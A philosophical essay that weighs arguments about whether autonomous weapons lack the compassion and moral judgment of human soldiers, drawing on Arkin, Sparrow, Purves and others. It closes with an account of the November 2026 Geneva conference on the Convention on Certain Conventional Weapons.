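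Sparrow accepts that in some settings machines might already distinguish military from civilian targets well, perhaps even better than people. There are few civilians at sea or in the air, for example, and tanks, aircraft and warships have distinctive shapes and signals. Recognizing an enemy who can no longer fight is harder. A warship with a hole below the waterline may need its whole crew just to stay afloat, yet look the same on radar as one about to attack. On land, a badly wounded soldier in a field may look like one lying in ambush. Arkin's case is therefore weakest where the target is a person, which is also where compassion would matter most.

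### Compassion as a restraint

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch argued that emotions protect civilians as well as endanger them. Most people find it hard to kill another person, and a soldier who can imagine being in that person's place has a reason to hesitate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised similar concerns with the Human Rights Council in 2013 and asked states to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules.

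George Orwell described such a case in an essay about the Spanish Civil War. He was lying within range of the enemy trench when a man jumped out and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed too much like himself.

The laws of war allowed Orwell to fire, because the man was an enemy soldier who had not surrendered. A machine that obeyed those laws perfectly could have killed him. Arkin's claim that the laws of war already contain compassion does not cover this case, because Orwell was more merciful than they required.

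Leveringhaus makes this freedom central to his objection to autonomous weapons. A soldier with an enemy in her sights can decide not to shoot, out of pity or for any other reason, whereas an autonomous weapon that has identified its target will carry out its program. The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn makes the related argument that even in a just war, killing an enemy soldier is at most permissible, and nobody has a moral duty to kill a particular person. A human being can therefore spare him without doing wrong, but engineers remove that possibility if they turn the permission into an instruction for a machine.

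Engineers could program a gun to spare anyone who was half-dressed or running away, or to fire only at people who were about to attack. Such a gun might have spared the half-dressed man Orwell chose not to shoot, without feeling anything. But its makers would have to think of his case beforehand. Armies tolerate occasional mercy from soldiers partly because they don't have to authorize it, whereas here an army would have to accept a rule that let many lawful targets escape.

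Another reply is that a soldier who is free to disobey orders and spare people out of pity is also free to murder them out of hatred, so a machine that can do neither may be safer overall. That depends on whether soldiers kill more harmless people out of fear, anger or revenge than they spare whom a rule-following machine would kill. Arkin's evidence bears on the killings and Orwell's story on the sparing, but nobody has measured both in the same war. Since compassion also favors people whom the soldier can picture or who resemble him, soldiers may spare the fewest people where civilians most need it, in a war between people who look and speak differently.

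Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument that does not depend on these averages. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs thousands of people to obey him, and sometimes they refuse to fire on the crowd. With autonomous weapons, he would need only a few technicians. A robot with Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks prohibited attacks, could also refuse an unlawful order, but only if the ruler chose to prohibit such attacks. Arkin's comparison assumes an army that wants its weapons to obey the law, but soldiers' refusal is most valuable when their commanders don't want to obey it.

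Heyns also objected that someone facing a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy", a line that Renic and Schwarz quote in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). This seems true of the gun at the checkpoint, but it is equally true of a shell fired from ten miles away, which most people regard as a lawful weapon. So the objection is not specific to autonomous weapons, but it does count against replacing a sentry with one, because a stranger could have appealed to the sentry.

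### Judgment that nobody can write down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, agreed with the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons but thought philosophers had defended it badly. They offered two arguments of their own, the first about what a machine can work out.

Many philosophers doubt that anyone could write morality down as rules that a person without moral understanding could follow. Even philosophers who believe in general principles think that applying them takes judgment. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. A machine that can only follow a written procedure will sooner or later meet a case that the procedure gets wrong, and it will have no way of noticing.

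Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones. A soldier who takes a spade for a rifle makes an empirical mistake. One who knows what to do but reacts too slowly makes a practical mistake. They grant that machines, which don't get tired, bored or angry, may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. A moral mistake would be to recognize that a man with a rifle is a shepherd who carries it against wolves, and still conclude that he may be shot.

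This argument has become somewhat weaker since 2015. Nobody gave language models a complete set of moral rules, yet they can identify most of what philosophers think matters in a dilemma, because they learned from examples. So even if people cannot write morality down, a machine may still be able to apply it. Irrelevant details can still sway the models' verdicts, so a weapon that relied on such a model might make many moral mistakes. But soldiers make moral mistakes too, and a machine that made fewer would meet the objection, so the argument can show at most that present machines are not good enough.

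### Killing for no reason of one's own

The second argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Purves and colleagues think it matters why an agent kills, as well as whom. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country fights a just war against a state where many of them live. He kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys all the rules and is unmoved by the deaths he causes. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either to war. Purves and colleagues think a machine resembles the sociopath, because it cannot regard anything as a reason for what it does. They connect this with the requirement, dating back to Augustine, that people fight with the right intention.

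They anticipate the reply that every army contains some sociopaths. That is true, but they see a difference between accepting that a few will get through screening and making it a policy to send many.

The racist does not help the argument much, because he is motivated by hatred, which a gun does not feel. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but he may make us uneasy because we suspect that he will stop obeying the rules, since nothing in him objects to breaking them. We are meant to assume that he will keep obeying them, which is hard to do while imagining him with a rifle. If I try, my unease about his effect on civilians mostly disappears. I would still think less of him as a person, but that does not mean he wronged the people he lawfully killed.

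Land mines create a further difficulty. Suppose engineers improve a mine so that it can tell soldiers from children and explodes only under soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept that the improved mine would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because only the improved one chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that anyone deciding whether to use it must weigh this objection against the benefit of sparing children. The benefit plainly outweighs the objection. But it is strange that a change that spares children should give the mine a moral defect, and this casts doubt on the principle behind the objection.

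Purves and colleagues treat the objection as a serious consideration that saving many lives could outweigh, so they do not rule out autonomous weapons absolutely. They also hope that it does not count against driverless cars, which may sometimes have to choose whom to hit. If Semler is right that a machine without feelings could act for moral reasons, the objection might not apply to a more advanced weapon at all.

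### Sparrow on respect for the enemy

Sparrow looks for the wrong in the relationship between the killer and the person killed. He starts from an essay on war by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that anything we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". Even an enemy should be able to recognize that someone is fighting *him* because of what he is doing, not just clearing an obstacle. On this view, soldiers spare civilians out of respect for them as persons, and the same respect limits what soldiers may do to each other.

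If a machine decides to attack, nobody has this relationship with the victim. In a sense, no person has decided that the victim should die, and Sparrow finds that profoundly disrespectful.

Sparrow then raises the main difficulty himself. The argument treats the robot as the killer, but a robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool an officer uses to kill. The relationship that counts would then be between the officer and the victim. The officer does not know whom the robot will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates a thousand kilometers away. A mine is an even closer match, because its victim is still undetermined when a soldier lays it. If people can respect their victims when using these weapons, they should be able to do so when using autonomous ones.

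He still criticizes the weapons' defenders because they tend to praise a machine for making complex decisions by itself and then describe it as a mere instrument. The more the machine decides, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out the officer's intention. But he admits that some autonomous weapons will probably have no agency.

Sparrow therefore falls back on a different argument, about what a way of killing expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention and may differ between societies, but the duty not to show it is more fundamental. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes this as evidence that most people already see such killing as treating human beings like vermin. If they do, an officer who sends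 a robot to kill expresses contempt, whatever she privately feels. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify a treaty that classes autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, though he admits that the case is weaker than many campaigners would like.

A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones does not exist. If bombs and missiles can be compatible with respect, so can robots, and if robots are not, armies will also have to give up many weapons they already use. The reply adds that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending robots, sending the robots is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

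The reply is convincing against Sparrow's first argument, as he partly concedes. It has less force against the second, because conventions need not be consistent. Many people would be insulted if a host served them dinner in a clean dog bowl, even if the host explained that it was as good as a plate. Similarly, people may see contempt in killing by robot but not in killing by missile, even if they cannot justify the difference.

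But a death is much worse than an insult. If the robot would kill two farmers and the soldiers five, the three who would live have a much stronger claim than anyone who objects to the symbolism. A survey of public hostility is also weak evidence of a convention about respect. Some respondents may just have feared that the robots would malfunction. If so, their hostility would fade once the robots proved reliable, and Sparrow's argument would weaken as it did.

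### Atrocities in cold blood

Arkin's case assumes that men commit atrocities when fear or fury makes them lose control. Renic and Schwarz accept that this happens but think Arkin overlooks much of the worst killing in history, which was calm, organized and bureaucratic.

Renic and Schwarz give examples from several wars. In South Africa, the British commander Herbert Kitchener had his troops sweep the country for Boer guerrillas in drives that resembled a sporting shoot, and success meant a good weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. Nazi officials sorted concentration camp prisoners by the colored triangles on their uniforms. In Vietnam, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, tried to run the war by numbers, above all the body count, which encouraged troops to count any dead Vietnamese person as an enemy. More recently, an American intelligence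 source said that analysts in the drone program stopped using the names of the people they tracked and thought of each as a "selector". Renic and Schwarz stress that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide, but they think extreme cases make it easier to see what can go wrong in milder ones.

The psychologist Herbert Kelman identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence and help explain how ordinary people come to take part in it. Authorization lets people feel that someone higher up has already settled the moral question. Routinization breaks the work into small tasks, so they think about the details and seldom have to decide anything. Dehumanization persuades them that moral rules don't apply to the victims.

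Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage all three. An operator who doesn't understand how the system produced its result tends to defer to it, especially if she has only seconds to object. The system also turns people into data. An image classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers and returns a category with a degree of confidence, which at the checkpoint might be "attacker, 91 percent". A man can end up in that category because of correlations that he can't dispute and that have little to do with what he is doing or intends.

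This is a good answer to the claim that removing anger removes the main cause of atrocity. A weapon that lacks anger does not protect people from an army that has decided to kill everyone in a conical hat. Kelman's account may even understate the problem. Commanders have needed authorization and routine because most soldiers are reluctant to kill defenseless people. A machine has no such reluctance, so an army using one could do without both.

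But the historical cases also count against human soldiers. Kitchener's troops and the guards in the camps were people with ordinary feelings, and their compassion did not stop the killing. If a bureaucracy can overcome compassion so easily, it is a less dependable safeguard than Human Rights Watch suggests. In Vietnam, the harm began with a bad measure of success, and a machine given the same measure would do at least as much harm. But a machine with a strict rule against firing on unarmed people might have done less harm than the troops did, if it could tell who was unarmed.

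Renic and Schwarz reply that such hopes are too abstract, because they leave out the past conduct of the armies that buy these weapons, and the fact that those armies want them largely for speed. Barack Obama said the machinery of the drone program had become too easy to use, and that he had to remind people that it "isn't target practice." Standards slipped even though human pilots were flying the drones and a president was paying attention. This seems to me the most useful part of their argument, because it shifts attention from what a well-behaved gun would do to one stranger to how many more guns an army would set up, and how carelessly, if guarding a road took so little effort.

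### The weapon or the people who send it?

Some of these arguments assume that the weapon itself does something wrong. Sparrow's first argument works only if the weapon is the killer. The argument from right reasons works only if the weapon chooses whom to kill but cannot choose for a reason. It has to choose because the objection doesn't apply to a mine, which chooses nothing. Such a weapon would be an agent in one respect but not in another, and it is doubtful that anything fits this description. If the weapon really decides on a target, it may have reasons for its decision. If it is only a mechanism, there is nobody in it who could fail to have the right intention.

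The philosopher Deane Baker thinks that people always make the decision to kill and that an autonomous weapon carries it out. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller similarly says that such weapons only execute the rules people programmed into them. Thompson Chengeta, another legal scholar, answers that designing a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control amounts to delegating the judgment to it. Renic and Schwarz side with Chengeta and point out that engineers train these systems as well as program them, so nobody wrote the rules the systems execute.

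The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Suppose a father leaves his young children for the weekend with a robot that dispenses food on a timer. He has delegated their care in the sense that nobody else will look after them, but it is he who has neglected them, not the robot. An officer can likewise leave a road to be guarded by a machine that can't take responsibility for it, and the complaint is then against her.

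The compassion argument works well in this form, which doesn't require the gun to be callous. An officer who posts a soldier leaves open the possibility that he will see something in the stranger that nobody foresaw and let him live. If she posts the gun instead, she decides in advance that no one who matches the profile will receive mercy. Leveringhaus's and Misselhorn's points about the freedom not to kill also apply to her, because she is the one who gave that freedom up.

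The same is true of an officer who orders a bombardment, so this wrong is not unique to autonomous weapons. Whether the gun is worse depends on what it replaces. It might be an improvement on an artillery barrage, since it at least scans for a target before it fires. If it replaces a sentry, it removes the one person who could have taken pity on the stranger. But if that sentry would have been the frightened soldier, the stranger may be better off with the gun.

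Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers the burden of killing and the lasting distress that often follows it. That would benefit people like Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient. Renic and Schwarz begin their essay with a letter to him from the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that technology would let people take part in killings too large and remote for them to imagine. Eatherly's guilt did not help the people who were killed, but soldiers' distress gives a country a reason to ask whether its next war is necessary, and the country would lose that reason if nobody came home distressed.

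### From compassion to control

Diplomats discuss compassion mainly in terms of humanity and conscience. Since 1899, treaties on the laws of war have included the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause places people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that treating people humanely requires compassion, and that weapons without it therefore violate the clause. If that is right, Sparrow's survey of public hostility would also have some legal relevance. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful.

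Public appeals use similar language. In August 2026, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Formal proposals usually demand human control. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

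A treaty can require control more easily than compassion, because inspectors can check whether an operator is able to stop an attack but not whether she cares about the target. But an operator who approves forty targets an hour from a list has some control and may still feel nothing for any of them. If what matters is that someone could take pity on the target, a treaty would have to guarantee the operator enough time and information to see him as a person, as well as a way to abort the attack.

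### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States had a chance to start negotiating such a treaty at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin that year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states were in favor by the middle of the week. Jurist describes them as at least open to the idea.

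The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Most participating governments answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, so his account is not neutral, but it is the most detailed. The conference should have ended on Friday, but at about two o'clock on Saturday morning delegates were looking at a draft in which they would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate"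 and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States adopted the weaker version on 21 November. It gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus, and postpones deciding whether that instrument will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also welcomed it, but told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the glass might be half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Elke Schwarz, who had warned of cold and systematic killing, called the outcome a "damp squib" that threatened human control and human life.

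The disagreement in Geneva was mostly about whether the law needed to change and who could veto the change. A state could believe that compassion matters a great deal in war and still oppose a treaty because it expected its enemies to cheat. Another could vote for a treaty only because its rivals were ahead in building the weapons. The experts will spend the next two years drafting the text and must also recommend whether it should be legally binding.
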